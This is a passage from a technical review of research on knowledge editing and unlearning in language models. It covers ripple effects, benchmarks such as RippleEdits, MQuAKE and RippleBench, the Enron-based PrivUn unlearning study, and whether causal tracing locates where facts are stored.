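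ROME's scores rose with model size, from a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights up to GPT-NeoX. Larger models may handle these edits better, but the models in this comparison are all small by current standards.

In-context edits, which added a sentence to the prompt giving the new fact after the words "Imagine that", did better than any of the weight edits. They beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. The researchers could also use them on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that outsiders could not edit directly. GPT-3 averaged 82.8% on recent facts, 90.3% on random ones and 77.7% on popular ones.

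But GPT-3 scored only 31.0% on logical generalisation for popular subjects, compared with 86.1% on Compositionality I. A model can therefore have the new fact in its prompt and combine it with a second fact most of the time, yet miss the seemingly simpler consequence that the relation also holds in reverse. LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, did about as well as GPT-3 on recent and popular facts, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

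### Old answers, wrong answers and no answer

A model that still gives old answers about dependent facts after an edit may be storing those facts separately from the edited one. To see how often models gave old answers, Cohen and colleagues read 200 failed answers for each combination of model and method in the table below. They sorted them into old answers, withheld answers (such as "unknown" or "a mystery") and wrong or unrelated answers.

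| Model | Edit | Old answer (%) | Withheld (%) | Wrong or unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ROME | 27 | 31 | 42 |
| GPT-2 | In-context | 32 | 27 | 41 |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | In-context | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5 | 45 | 34.5 |
| LLaMA | In-context | 11 | 71 | 18 |

In every row, at least two thirds of the failures were not the old answer. After a ROME edit, the model had usually lost the old value without reaching the new one, so the failures don't seem to come from a separate copy of the old value that the edit missed.

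The share of old answers is probably an underestimate for dependent facts, though, because the researchers sampled from all the failed questions, including questions about facts that should have stayed the same. The old answer to those questions is correct, so it can't appear among the failures. Some of the wrong and withheld answers in the table are therefore about facts that the edit shouldn't have changed, rather than dependent facts it failed to update.

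When in-context edits to the two larger models failed, it was mostly because the model gave no answer. GPT-3 also withheld an answer in 49 of 100 sampled responses to logical generalisation questions, compared with 28 for LLaMA, which may explain why GPT-3 scored lower on that test despite being larger. "Unknown" may be the most sensible reply when the rule behind a question is debatable, as with the mother of a new half-sibling.

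### Longer chains of facts

RippleEdits only tests facts within two steps of the edited fact. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts to answer. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change.

Each case in MQuAKE is a chain of two to four triples from Wikidata, and an edit changes at least one of them. The chains use 37 relations and entities from the most common fifth in Wikidata. GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of the question for each chain, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. One part of the benchmark uses invented facts, and a smaller part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases in which the facts really changed.

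The results were worse than for RippleEdits. In *MQuAKE*'s tests with invented facts, GPT-J answered 43.4% of multi-hop questions correctly before editing and 7.6% after ROME edits. Editing methods often did well, however, on questions that only reworded the edited fact. One proposed reason, from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, is that when a question doesn't name a person, models look that person up in deeper layers than those that editors change.

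Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark in *MQuAKE-Remastered* and found several kinds of error, so these figures may not be fully reliable. Many of the errors arose because the benchmark's designers missed ripple effects between test cases, where an edit in one case changes the correct answer in another. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States, while another depends on his citizenship but expects the original answer. If a researcher applies the first edit and then asks the second question, a model that has absorbed the edit is marked wrong.

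Conflicts of this kind are common when researchers make many edits at once. After Zhong and colleagues applied the edits from 100 random cases, the recorded answers were wrong for 67% of the cases in the commonly used subset of 3,000 and 76% of those in MQuAKE-T. The researchers had not edited these cases, and most earlier studies scored only edited ones. However, conflicts also arise among edited cases. When all 3,000 were edited, 998 had wrong recorded answers, a number that *DeepEdit* (2024) had already reported.

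These errors can hide real differences between methods. On 1,000 edited cases, GWalk, the auditors' own method, scored 36.1% on the original benchmark and 57.4% on the corrected one, while MeLLo, the method introduced with MQuAKE, scored 14.4% and 14.6%. Both methods keep the new facts outside the model and look them up when needed, so the comparison shows little about weight edits.

The audit casts less doubt on the sharp fall in GPT-J's score after ROME edits. That fall was measured by editing the facts for one question at a time, where neither kind of conflict occurs. Some of the questions were still faulty because GPT-3.5 had left out a link in the chain. For a chain about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, for instance, all three versions of the question ask only about Mohler's own religion, so no edit to his employer could change the answer. Such omissions affected 672 cases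 in the subset of 3,000 (22%) and 2,830 in the full set of about 9,200 (31%). Even if GPT-J had answered all of these correctly before the edit and none afterwards, they would explain at most 31 points of a fall of about 36, and they probably explain much less.

### Facts that lead back to the old answer

RippleEdits and MQuAKE mostly test whether a model can infer the consequences of a new fact. A model may also still hold facts that imply the old one. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The model may name the new school when asked directly, but if it still places Harry in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, a series of questions will lead back to Hogwarts.

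Their test set, KnowGIC, contains 1,406 samples drawn from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter example. To build the chains, the researchers start with one fact and prompt the unedited model to reason step by step about it. They extract further triples from its reasoning, ask the model about those, and join the results into a graph. People remove hallucinated triples and add missing ones. Each path through the graph from the subject to the old answer becomes a series of up to five questions, in which each answer is the starting point for the next question.

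Baser and colleagues call a fact "deep edited" up to n steps if the old value cannot be deduced in n or fewer steps from the facts the model retains. Their measure, indirect fact recovery, captures the extent to which the old value can still be deduced this way. They tested five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a case study of AlphaEdit, the original fact could still be deduced in more than 80% of samples. The methods also had difficulty suppressing the old fact without damaging related ones.

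Each step in this test is a separate question, so the model doesn't have to combine facts by itself. A model that fails most of MQuAKE could still supply every fact someone needs to reconstruct the old answer. This matters for edits about people because biographical facts often support one another. If an edit changed Prince's birthplace but the model could still name the hospital where he was born, someone could recover the old city by asking where that hospital is.

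Deciding what a consistent model should do instead is harder. A model that puts Harry at Ilvermorny has to drop either the fact that he is in Gryffindor or the fact that Gryffindor is a Hogwarts house, and the edit doesn't determine which. Moving Gryffindor would also affect the model's answers about everyone else in that house. A high recovery score shows that the model's facts are inconsistent with the edit, but a low score doesn't show that the model resolved the conflict sensibly, since it may have lost the supporting facts altogether.

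### Similar failures in 2026

GPT-J, released in 2021, was still a common test model in 2026. In January 2026, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* used it to test edits on two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The June 2026 study by Huang and colleagues measured the two ripple rates introduced earlier on GPT-J, using edits from RippleEdits. Across five editing methods, the rates averaged 62.5% for propagation and 64.7% for damage.

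The damage rate is a share of all the protected facts, including those GPT-J got wrong before editing. Since those can't count as damage, GPT-J lost at least 64.7% of the protected facts it did know. This is close to what Cohen and colleagues found for relation specificity on GPT-2.

The propagation rate is harder to compare with the earlier results because Huang and colleagues used the edits from RippleEdits but made their own lists of dependent and protected facts. They took logical rules from Wikidata, kept those that a language model also recognised, and applied them to each edit. For example, if the president of the United States changes from Biden to Trump, a rule changes the first lady from Jill Biden to Melania Trump. A language model checked a sample of these facts and rated 95.1% of the dependent facts and 96.8% of the protected ones as correctly assigned.

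With this list, ROME had a propagation rate of 60.5% on GPT-J. In the original RippleEdits tests, ROME's logical generalisation score for popular subjects on the same model was 5.5%. The two measures differ, but a gap this large suggests that a propagation score depends heavily on who writes the list and which consequences they include.

### What the failures go along with

Huang and colleagues looked for features of the facts around an edit that might predict both rates. They measured three such features on GPT-J before editing it, and divided the edits into three equal groups by each feature.

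One feature is the closeness of the keys. As described earlier, damage rose with closeness, while propagation was best at moderate closeness.

Another measure is the cosine between the gradients of two facts, which indicates how much updating one already tends to change the other. For most methods, edits with higher values propagated more, and the link with damage was weaker. So some of the entanglement that training creates may help a model update related facts.

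The clearest warning of damage was how tightly the protected facts cluster. If an edit has N protected facts with keys k₁ to k_N, and their average is k̄, the density is

λ = 1 / [(1/N) Σⱼ ‖kⱼ − k̄‖²]

A high λ means the keys lie close together. Edits near dense clusters did more damage without a comparable gain in propagation. Facts about one person are an extreme case, because they share the same key when the prompts begin with the person's name.

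Huang and colleagues treat the other two patterns, like closeness, only as correlations. Subjects with dense clusters may also differ in other ways, such as how often they appeared in the training data, and those differences could be causing the damage instead.

They do prove a more limited result about closeness. Suppose that an edit must leave a protected fact exactly as it was, and that the edit can multiply the length of any key by at most B. Let d be the absolute cosine between the key of the edited fact, k, and the key of that protected fact. The edit can act only through the part of k at right angles to the protected key, whose length is ‖k‖√(1 − d²). The shift r in the value of the edited fact therefore satisfies

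‖r‖ ≤ B‖k‖√(1 − d²)

At a cosine of 0.6, the largest possible shift is 80% of what it would be without the constraint. At 0.98 it is about 20%, and at 1 the edit is impossible. This limit applies to a single layer and to perfect preservation, so a real editor can avoid it by accepting a little damage or by using other layers.

### Planning the consequences in advance

Huang and colleagues used these findings to design an editing method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which chooses new values for the edited fact and its listed consequences together. One penalty discourages large shifts in facts whose keys are close to protected ones. Another discourages very different values for dependent facts with similar keys. JNO abandons the edit if a final check finds that the planned values would not produce the intended answers.

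The researchers made 839 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of ten, using facts about popular subjects from RippleEdits, and compared JNO with nine other methods. The table gives the scores for ROME, for the best competing method on each test, and for JNO. "Two-hop reasoning" combines the two compositionality tests.

| Test | ROME (%) | Best competing method (%) | JNO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 53.8 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
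| Two-hop reasoning | 37.3 | 49.3 | 58.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 58.2 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 36.1 | 58.7 | 72.4 |
| Preservation | 36.1 | 49.7 | 63.8 |

JNO improved both propagation and preservation, which suggests that there is no strict trade-off between them. Its two penalties mostly affected different scores. Removing the penalty on shifts near protected facts lowered relation specificity by 16 points and preservation by 19. Removing the other penalty lowered each of the three propagation scores by about 11 points. The scores include the 3.7% of edits that the check rejected.

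Huang and colleagues gave every method in this comparison the listed consequences as extra edits alongside the original one, which the 2023 tests did not do. This may be why ROME scored 52.6% on logical generalisation with GPT-J, compared with 5.5% on popular subjects in the 2023 tests. If so, much of the improvement comes from editing in the consequences one by one, not from a single edit spreading to the facts that depend on it.

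The alias scores fell instead. ROME scored 62.9% on GPT-J and 58.2% on Llama 3, while every method scored at least 86.8% in 2023. Cohen and colleagues made one edit at a time and dropped those that failed, whereas the later scores include failed edits and were measured after hundreds of edits to the same model. The near-perfect transfer to a person's other names may therefore hold only for a single, successful edit.

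Huang and colleagues also show why no finite list of consequences can guarantee that an edit gets the others right. Two edits to a layer can produce identical values for every fact on the list but different values for a fact that is not on it. The list gives no reason to prefer the edit that gets the missing fact right without a further assumption about how that fact relates to the listed ones. A rule may update the first lady when the president changes, but an edit to a person's employer or place of birth can affect facts that no one thought to write a rule for.

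## How far does the unwanted change reach, and does it follow meaning?

Editing one fact can disturb unrelated facts, and relationships between people, such as family or work, predict poorly which ones are affected. Similarity inside the model is a better predictor. Similarity of topic also seems to matter, at least when researchers remove a whole subject area instead of changing one fact.

CounterFact's standard check for damage covers only nearby subjects that share the edited subject's original answer. In 2023, a stricter version called CounterFact+ gave an early sign that this check missed side effects. Wang and colleagues cite CounterFact+ as evidence that editing one subject disturbs others with similar internal vectors. Nobody can test every fact a model knows after every edit, so researchers have looked for a measure of closeness that identifies the facts at risk.

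### Distance in a knowledge graph

If damage followed human relations, an edit to Prince's siblings would do most harm to facts about his relatives and colleagues, and less to facts further away in a knowledge graph. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 XL. They took 30,319 triples about 10,571 entities from a public knowledge graph, used GPT-4o to turn them into prompts, and edited some of them. They then measured how much the edits raised the model's perplexity on the other triples. Perplexity shows how unexpected a text is to a model:

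PPL = exp[−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Wang and colleagues concluded that distance in the graph had no consistent link with damage. After 200 MEMIT edits at random places in the graph, perplexity rose by an average of 1.08 for facts one step from an edit, 1.42 for facts two steps away, and 4.05 for facts with no path to any edit. After 200 fine-tuning edits in one dense part of the graph, the order reversed, with average rises of 14.5, 8.9 and 7.0 for the same three groups. These averages are crude, because the same rise matters more for a fact whose perplexity was low to begin with.

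They also built a second graph, which joins triples with similar vectors, and compared both graphs with a map of the actual damage. To draw the map, they edited 100 triples one after another with MEMIT and linked each edited entity to the entities its edit affected most. As the edits accumulated, the map resembled the similarity graph more and the knowledge graph less. The match was only partial, since the map's links were spread more evenly over the entities than those in either graph.

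Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that even the best editing method had severe consequences for 16.51% of unrelated facts. They don't define "severe", and the figure is hard to reconcile with their later analysis, which counts a change as significant if it is more than two standard deviations above the average change. The changes roughly followed a normal distribution, in which only about 2.3% of values are that far above the average, and they say a single edit significantly changes only a few triples. The 16.51% may come from a different cutoff or from many edits at once, so it is weak evidence about how far one edit reaches.

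### Gradient similarity

Huang and colleagues were not the first to compare the gradients of two facts. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, had proposed the comparison two years earlier as a way to predict which facts an edit will affect. For two facts x and y, with questions q and answers a, their measure is

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

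The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single small step of ordinary training. If the step moves the weights by η∇P(aₓ | qₓ), where η is a small number, then the probability of the other answer changes by about

ΔP(a_y | q_y) ≈ η ∇P(aₓ | qₓ) · ∇P(a_y | q_y)

The dot product on the right is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two gradients, so a positive cosine raises both probabilities, whatever the two facts mean. ROME and MEMIT calculate the new weights from a formula instead of taking a gradient step, so it was unclear whether the measure would work for them.

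Qin and colleagues tested gradient similarity as a predictor with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mainly using the edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits. For questions whose answers should change after an edit, gradient similarity correlated strongly with how well the model updated the answers, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. For questions whose answers should stay the same, they found no significant correlation, so gradient similarity did not predict the unwanted changes. Huang and colleagues similarly found on GPT-J that gradient similarity was more strongly linked to propagation than to damage.

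Qin and colleagues also found cases in which the effects of an edit did not follow meaning. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, and the edit raised the probability of the same answer to both almost equally. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The edit favoured this wrong answer because the gradient for the edited fact was closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the one for "Arabic".

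By contrast, edits carried over poorly between languages. Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a bilingual model, in English or Chinese and asked about the same fact in the other language. The two versions mean the same thing, but their gradient similarities were mostly near zero.

### Similarity at the subject's name

CLaRE, the measure from Baser and colleagues, compares facts using vectors instead of gradients. Each fact's vector comes from the last token of its subject, at the last of the middle layers that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts. This is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct. A gradient has one number for every weight in the model, so storing one takes billions of bytes. A CLaRE vector takes a few thousand bytes, which makes it practical to compare every pair in a large collection of facts.

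Baser and colleagues assembled 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from MQuAKE, RippleEdits and Know-MRI. For each of the three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one to watch. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two methods designed to limit side effects, PRUNE and RECT. After each edit, they measured how far the model's whole set of output scores moved on the watched fact, and how much the log-probability of its original answer changed.

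The table gives the rank correlations between each predictor and the two measures of change. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predictor put all the pairs in the right order. Each range covers the five editing methods.

| Model | Measure of change | Gradient similarity | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Output scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
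| GPT-J | Output scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Output scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison. The exact figures for Llama 3 are in doubt, because a later analysis in the same paper, supposedly of the same pairs, gives correlations with output scores of 0.62 to 0.71. Even those are higher than the correlations for gradient similarity. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of damage, from slight to severe. Most pairs of facts in a model probably affect each other only slightly, and would be harder for a predictor to rank.

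An edit had little effect on the watched fact when the cosine score was below about 0.7, but the effect grew quickly above that. ROME and PRUNE caused the strongest and most widespread changes, while the changes from MEMIT and RECT were more local.

A high score indicated a risk of unwanted change but did not guarantee it. When Baser and colleagues changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital moved by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. Some of their other examples of "minimal" damage involve larger changes. When they changed the prize that the novelist Norman Mailer won in GPT-J, the log-probability of Ernest Hemingway's citizenship moved by 1.16, roughly a threefold change in probability.

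### Do facts about the same person drive the result?

CLaRE's success would be weak evidence of how far damage reaches if it came mostly from pairs of facts about the same subject. The two facts in such a pair have nearly identical vectors at the subject's name, and under the spillover formula, facts with the same key receive the full edit. These pairs would therefore score high on both closeness and damage. Baser and colleagues don't report how many of their 1,000 pairs share a subject, or what the correlations are without them.

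The evidence they do give is indirect. They linked every pair of facts with a score above 0.7 and used an algorithm to group the linked facts into clusters. In one GPT-J cluster, with 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, 87.9% of the links join facts about different subjects. Sharing a subject still makes a link much more likely, since 12.1% of the links join facts about the same subject, while fewer than 1% of all possible pairs in that cluster would do so if the facts were spread evenly across subjects. In a small GPT-2 XL cluster, with 54 facts about nine subjects, only 29.4% of the links join facts about different subjects. High scores therefore often link facts about different people, but these clusters describe the models before editing, so they don't show how much of the measured damage crossed from one subject to another.

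The facts with the most links differ between models. In GPT-J, the top 50 are all about film and music stars. Kate Winslet's citizenship comes first, with links (scores above 0.7) to 1,257 other facts, followed by several facts about Audrey Hepburn. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, most of the top facts are about countries, and the highest link counts are only 296 and 89, respectively. GPT-J seems to group famous entertainers together, which is a different kind of connection in meaning from family or work. Editing Winslet's birthplace could therefore put facts about other actresses at more risk than facts about her own sister. Baser and colleagues report only the number of links for each of these facts, so this is a guess, but other researchers could check it using the full graphs released with the paper.

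### Forgetting some people's details and losing others'

The most direct test with real people comes from unlearning. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages from employees of the US energy company that a federal regulator made public. They extracted private details such as email addresses, paired each with a person's name, and used one question template to ask the model for a given type of detail about a given person.

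They first trained Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model from 2024, on the emails and a set of news articles. They then applied 19 unlearning methods to a fraction of the private details, usually 20% or 50%, and tested the model on both those details and the rest. They asked for each detail directly, then with a few examples in the prompt, and then after further training on 50 examples, which can bring back details the model still stores but has stopped giving. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the news alone.

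The table shows results when the list covered 20% of the details. The first two result columns give the share of details the model produced, with listed details before the slash and unlisted ones after it. The news questions score measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Asked directly (%) | After further training (%) | News questions | MMLU |
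|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 60.6 | 27.4 | 52.6 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 55.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 / 0.4 | 54.3 / 54.7 | 26.7 | 52.6 |
| NPO | 0.5 / 0.5 | 56.8 / 58.2 | 23.8 | 52.5 |
| RMU | 0.0 / 0.0 | 18.3 / 20.3 | 8.4 | 50.5 |
| Shuffled details | 40.7 / 38.9 | 65.1 / 63.1 | 32.3 | 52.6 |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make the listed answers less likely. NPO (negative preference optimisation) does something similar but limits how far the change can go. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for the listed data towards a random direction. The last method trains the model on the listed questions with their answers shuffled, alongside normal training on news.

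For every method in the table, the unlisted details changed about as much as the listed ones. Gradient ascent and NPO brought direct answers below 1% for both groups, even when the list covered only 5% of the details. Chen and colleagues welcome this spread because a company that wants to remove private data cannot list every item. But it would be a serious problem for someone trying to remove one person and keep the rest.

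Most of the methods had only hidden the details. For 15 of the 19, the model produced a share of the details more than 50 percentage points higher after further training than when asked directly. RMU came closest to the model that never saw the emails, but its score on news questions fell from 27.4 to 8.4. Chen and colleagues traced this to the layers where the methods act. NPO left the model's internal vectors almost unchanged until about layer 24 of 28, while RMU changed them earlier and more strongly. Their own variant of RMU pulls the vectors from layer 20 onwards back towards those of the base model. With this variant, 34.1% of listed and 30.4% of unlisted details returned, and the news score stayed at 27.7.

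MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the original under all 19 methods. A model could therefore lose other people's details along with the listed ones and still keep nearly all the general knowledge that this test measures. However, the private details were added in a short round of extra training, and facts learned in main training may be harder to separate from the rest.

### Does the model's geometry explain the spread?

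Chen and colleagues then asked why some unlisted details faded more than others. They measured how much each detail's log-probability fell during unlearning and correlated this drop with three measures of closeness to the listed details. After gradient ascent, the correlation was 0.73 for gradient similarity, at most 0.36 for similarity between internal vectors, and −0.05 for closeness in the network of who emailed whom. The address of one of the best-connected people in that network became about 42 times more likely after unlearning. Chen and colleagues conclude that private details have no human-readable structure in the model and that gradients drive the ripple.

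The correlation with gradients is partly built into the method. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on detail i, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer. Gradient ascent moves the weights by η times the sum of the listed gradients, so for a small change the forgetting score is

Fᵢ ≈ η Σⱼ gᵢ · gⱼ

where j runs over the listed details. Chen and colleagues define gradient similarity as the dot product of two gradients, so the right-hand side is, apart from a constant, their own predictor. A strong correlation is what the arithmetic leads us to expect, and it falls short of 1 because real unlearning takes many steps that add up to a large change. With NPO, which weights the examples differently, the correlation was 0.55. The finding describes how gradient ascent works, but it doesn't explain why the gradients for different people's details point the same way.

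Baser and colleagues found that vectors predict damage better than gradients, while Chen and colleagues found the reverse. CLaRE reads the vector at the subject's name, where ROME and its successors make their changes. Chen and colleagues averaged the vectors over the words of the private detail and tested methods that follow gradients. In both studies, the better predictor was the one that most resembles the calculation the method performs, which helps explain why the results differ.

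The email network result also shows less than it seems to, because nobody's email address follows from a correspondent's. Cohen and colleagues defined ripple effects in terms of facts that follow from one another, such as who a sibling's siblings are. Even a model whose facts were connected perfectly logically would therefore show no spread along this network. The test is still evidence against the idea that forgetting one person damages a model's knowledge of that person's colleagues. Chen and colleagues claim that private details differ from general knowledge in this respect, but their test doesn't show this because they didn't run it on general knowledge. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on general knowledge and found no consistent effect of graph distance either.

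A simpler explanation for the spread is that the methods suppressed answers to a type of question. All the Enron questions have the same wording, so their gradients are probably similar whoever the question is about. The data that the methods had to preserve was news articles, which did not reward a model for still knowing other people's addresses. The results with shuffled details fit this explanation well. Training on wrong answers for a fifth of the questions made the model produce correct details far more often, and the increase was the same for people on and off the list. That training seems to have made the model more likely to answer such questions, just as gradient ascent made it less likely.

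Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, using 424 questions about dates and places of birth. Gradient ascent on 20% of these questions cut correct direct answers from 42.5% to zero for both listed and unlisted authors. These authors have no recorded links with each other, so the damage cannot have spread along such links. But this test also uses only two types of question, so it cannot rule out the simpler explanation. A better test would train the model to forget some Enron employees and remember others.

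Their check on an older model, GPT-2 Large, adds little. After further training on 50 examples, the model produced 46.7% of the private details if it had been trained on the emails and 42.1% if it hadn't. Many of the addresses may be easy to guess from a name, or the emails may have been in GPT-2's original training data. In either case, recovering a detail from that model is weak evidence about whether unlearning had removed it.

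### Distance between topics

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how damage changes with distance in meaning. They took 584 topics from WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. For each topic they found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles, then had a language model write multiple-choice questions about each article, 352,961 questions in all. They measured the distance between topics with a separate program that turns text into vectors, so the distances don't depend on the model they were testing.

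They define the ripple effect as a curve. At distance x from the removed topic, it is the average loss of accuracy:

R(x) = average of [accuracy before − accuracy after] over all topics at distance x

Rinberg and colleagues computed this curve for eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most near the removed topic, and accuracy recovered with distance for nearly all of them. The recovery was smooth with ELM, a method that erases a concept from a model's memory, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier work had tested the same unlearned models on MMLU and found little harm, because a general test contains few questions close to the removed topic.

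This seems to disagree with Wang and colleagues, who found no consistent decline with distance in a knowledge graph, but distance in a graph is different from similarity of topic. Minneapolis is one step from Prince, and a funk musician he never met may be several steps away, yet an article about the musician would have far more in common with one about Prince than an article about Minneapolis would. The interventions also differ, because removing all knowledge of a dangerous field affects many related facts at once. Together, the two studies suggest that unwanted change depends more on shared subject matter than on stated relations.

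People can be close to a topic in this sense. In RippleBench, one of the nearest neighbours of the 2001 anthrax attacks is Bruce Edwards Ivins, the scientist US investigators held responsible for them. If the same curve holds for people, a model that unlearned the attacks would probably also lose some of its knowledge of him.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the same topics. In the Enron experiment, however, unlearning reached details that no one had listed. Both results make sense if wording matters a great deal. The unlisted Enron questions had exactly the same form as the listed ones, while the RippleBench questions were new. In both studies, suppression was strongest where the form of the question matched.

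### What many edits do to the rest of the model

One edit usually does little damage, but the effect of a long series depends heavily on the method. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL, ten ROME edits raised average perplexity by less than seven points at every distance in the knowledge graph. By 50 edits, the increases ranged from 65 to more than 1,000 points, and facts with no path to any edit were damaged along with close neighbours, so the damage no longer followed closeness in the graph. MEND failed at about the same point. The models had begun to repeat the same words, and Wang and colleagues struck out these figures because they no longer measured anything useful.

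Such results can occur even when the model's weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues also tested SERAC, which stores edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of those edits. After 200 edits at random places in the graph, its perplexity had risen by 138 for facts one step from an edit and by 96 for facts with no path to one. The original model had not changed, so the classifier had presumably matched unrelated questions to stored edits.

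MEMIT did much less damage, and a second round of edits could partly repair it. The repair method, Selective Impact Revision, finds the facts whose perplexity has risen most and edits their correct values back in. After 200 random edits, restoring the five worst-affected facts reduced the average perplexity rise for facts with no path to an edit from 4.05 to 1.24. Restoring ten reduced it only to 1.53, possibly because the extra edits caused further damage.

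## Do these failures come from the model's knowledge or from the editing method?

Both seem to contribute, and the method probably accounts for more of the failure to update dependent facts than many tests suggest. Reading a failed edit as evidence of how the model stores its knowledge relies on four assumptions:

- The edit changed the weights that store the fact.
- The model stores the fact only there.
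- The researchers know which other facts should have changed.
- A different way of making the edit would have failed too.

Researchers have found problems with all four.

### Edits work in layers where tracing does not find the fact

ROME edits the middle layers because causal tracing found that those layers matter most for recalling facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, then used ROME to edit the fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in probability it achieved for the new answer:

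score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures slightly understate how useful tracing is, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with GPT-2 XL, with three other editing methods, and when they scored edits by whether neighbouring subjects kept their answers. Tracing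 did not help much with erasing facts either. The researchers tested only short English prompts on two fairly small models, so larger models may behave differently.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. A transformer builds up information about a subject layer by layer, so an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. An edit can therefore succeed without changing the weights that originally stored the fact, and a differently worded question could still retrieve the old fact. The damage to the model's other facts about a person may also come more from the strength of the new signal than from how the model stored those facts.

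Some researchers make a stronger claim about storage, called the knowledge-neuron thesis. They hold that a model recalls each fact through a handful of neurons, each of which is one entry in an MLP's key vector. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the usual search for such neurons to grammar instead of facts. In BERT, a Google model from 2018, they found one neuron that responded to "this" and "that" and another that responded to "these" and "those".

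Switching off the plural neuron made words such as "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to. The neuron seems to track which words often occur together, not a rule of grammar. Switching off the neurons changed the model's preferred word in at most 5.2% of test sentences. Earlier tests of such edits on facts had success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and the dataset.

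Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, which succeeded on 96% to 100% of direct prompts with GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B but scored much lower when they reversed the fact or replaced a word with a synonym. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Rome was the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

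They conclude that the thesis is "at best, an oversimplification" and that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge. The ROME results don't quite establish this. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for both phrases, so the edit made consistent answers inconsistent. This shows that the edit was narrow, but not whether the unedited model held one fact about dentists or several separate associations.

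### A person whose name is not in the question

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon as the performer and then find his wife, Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where in a model these two lookups happen, using 82,020 such questions built from Wikidata and six models with between 7 and 70 billion weights.

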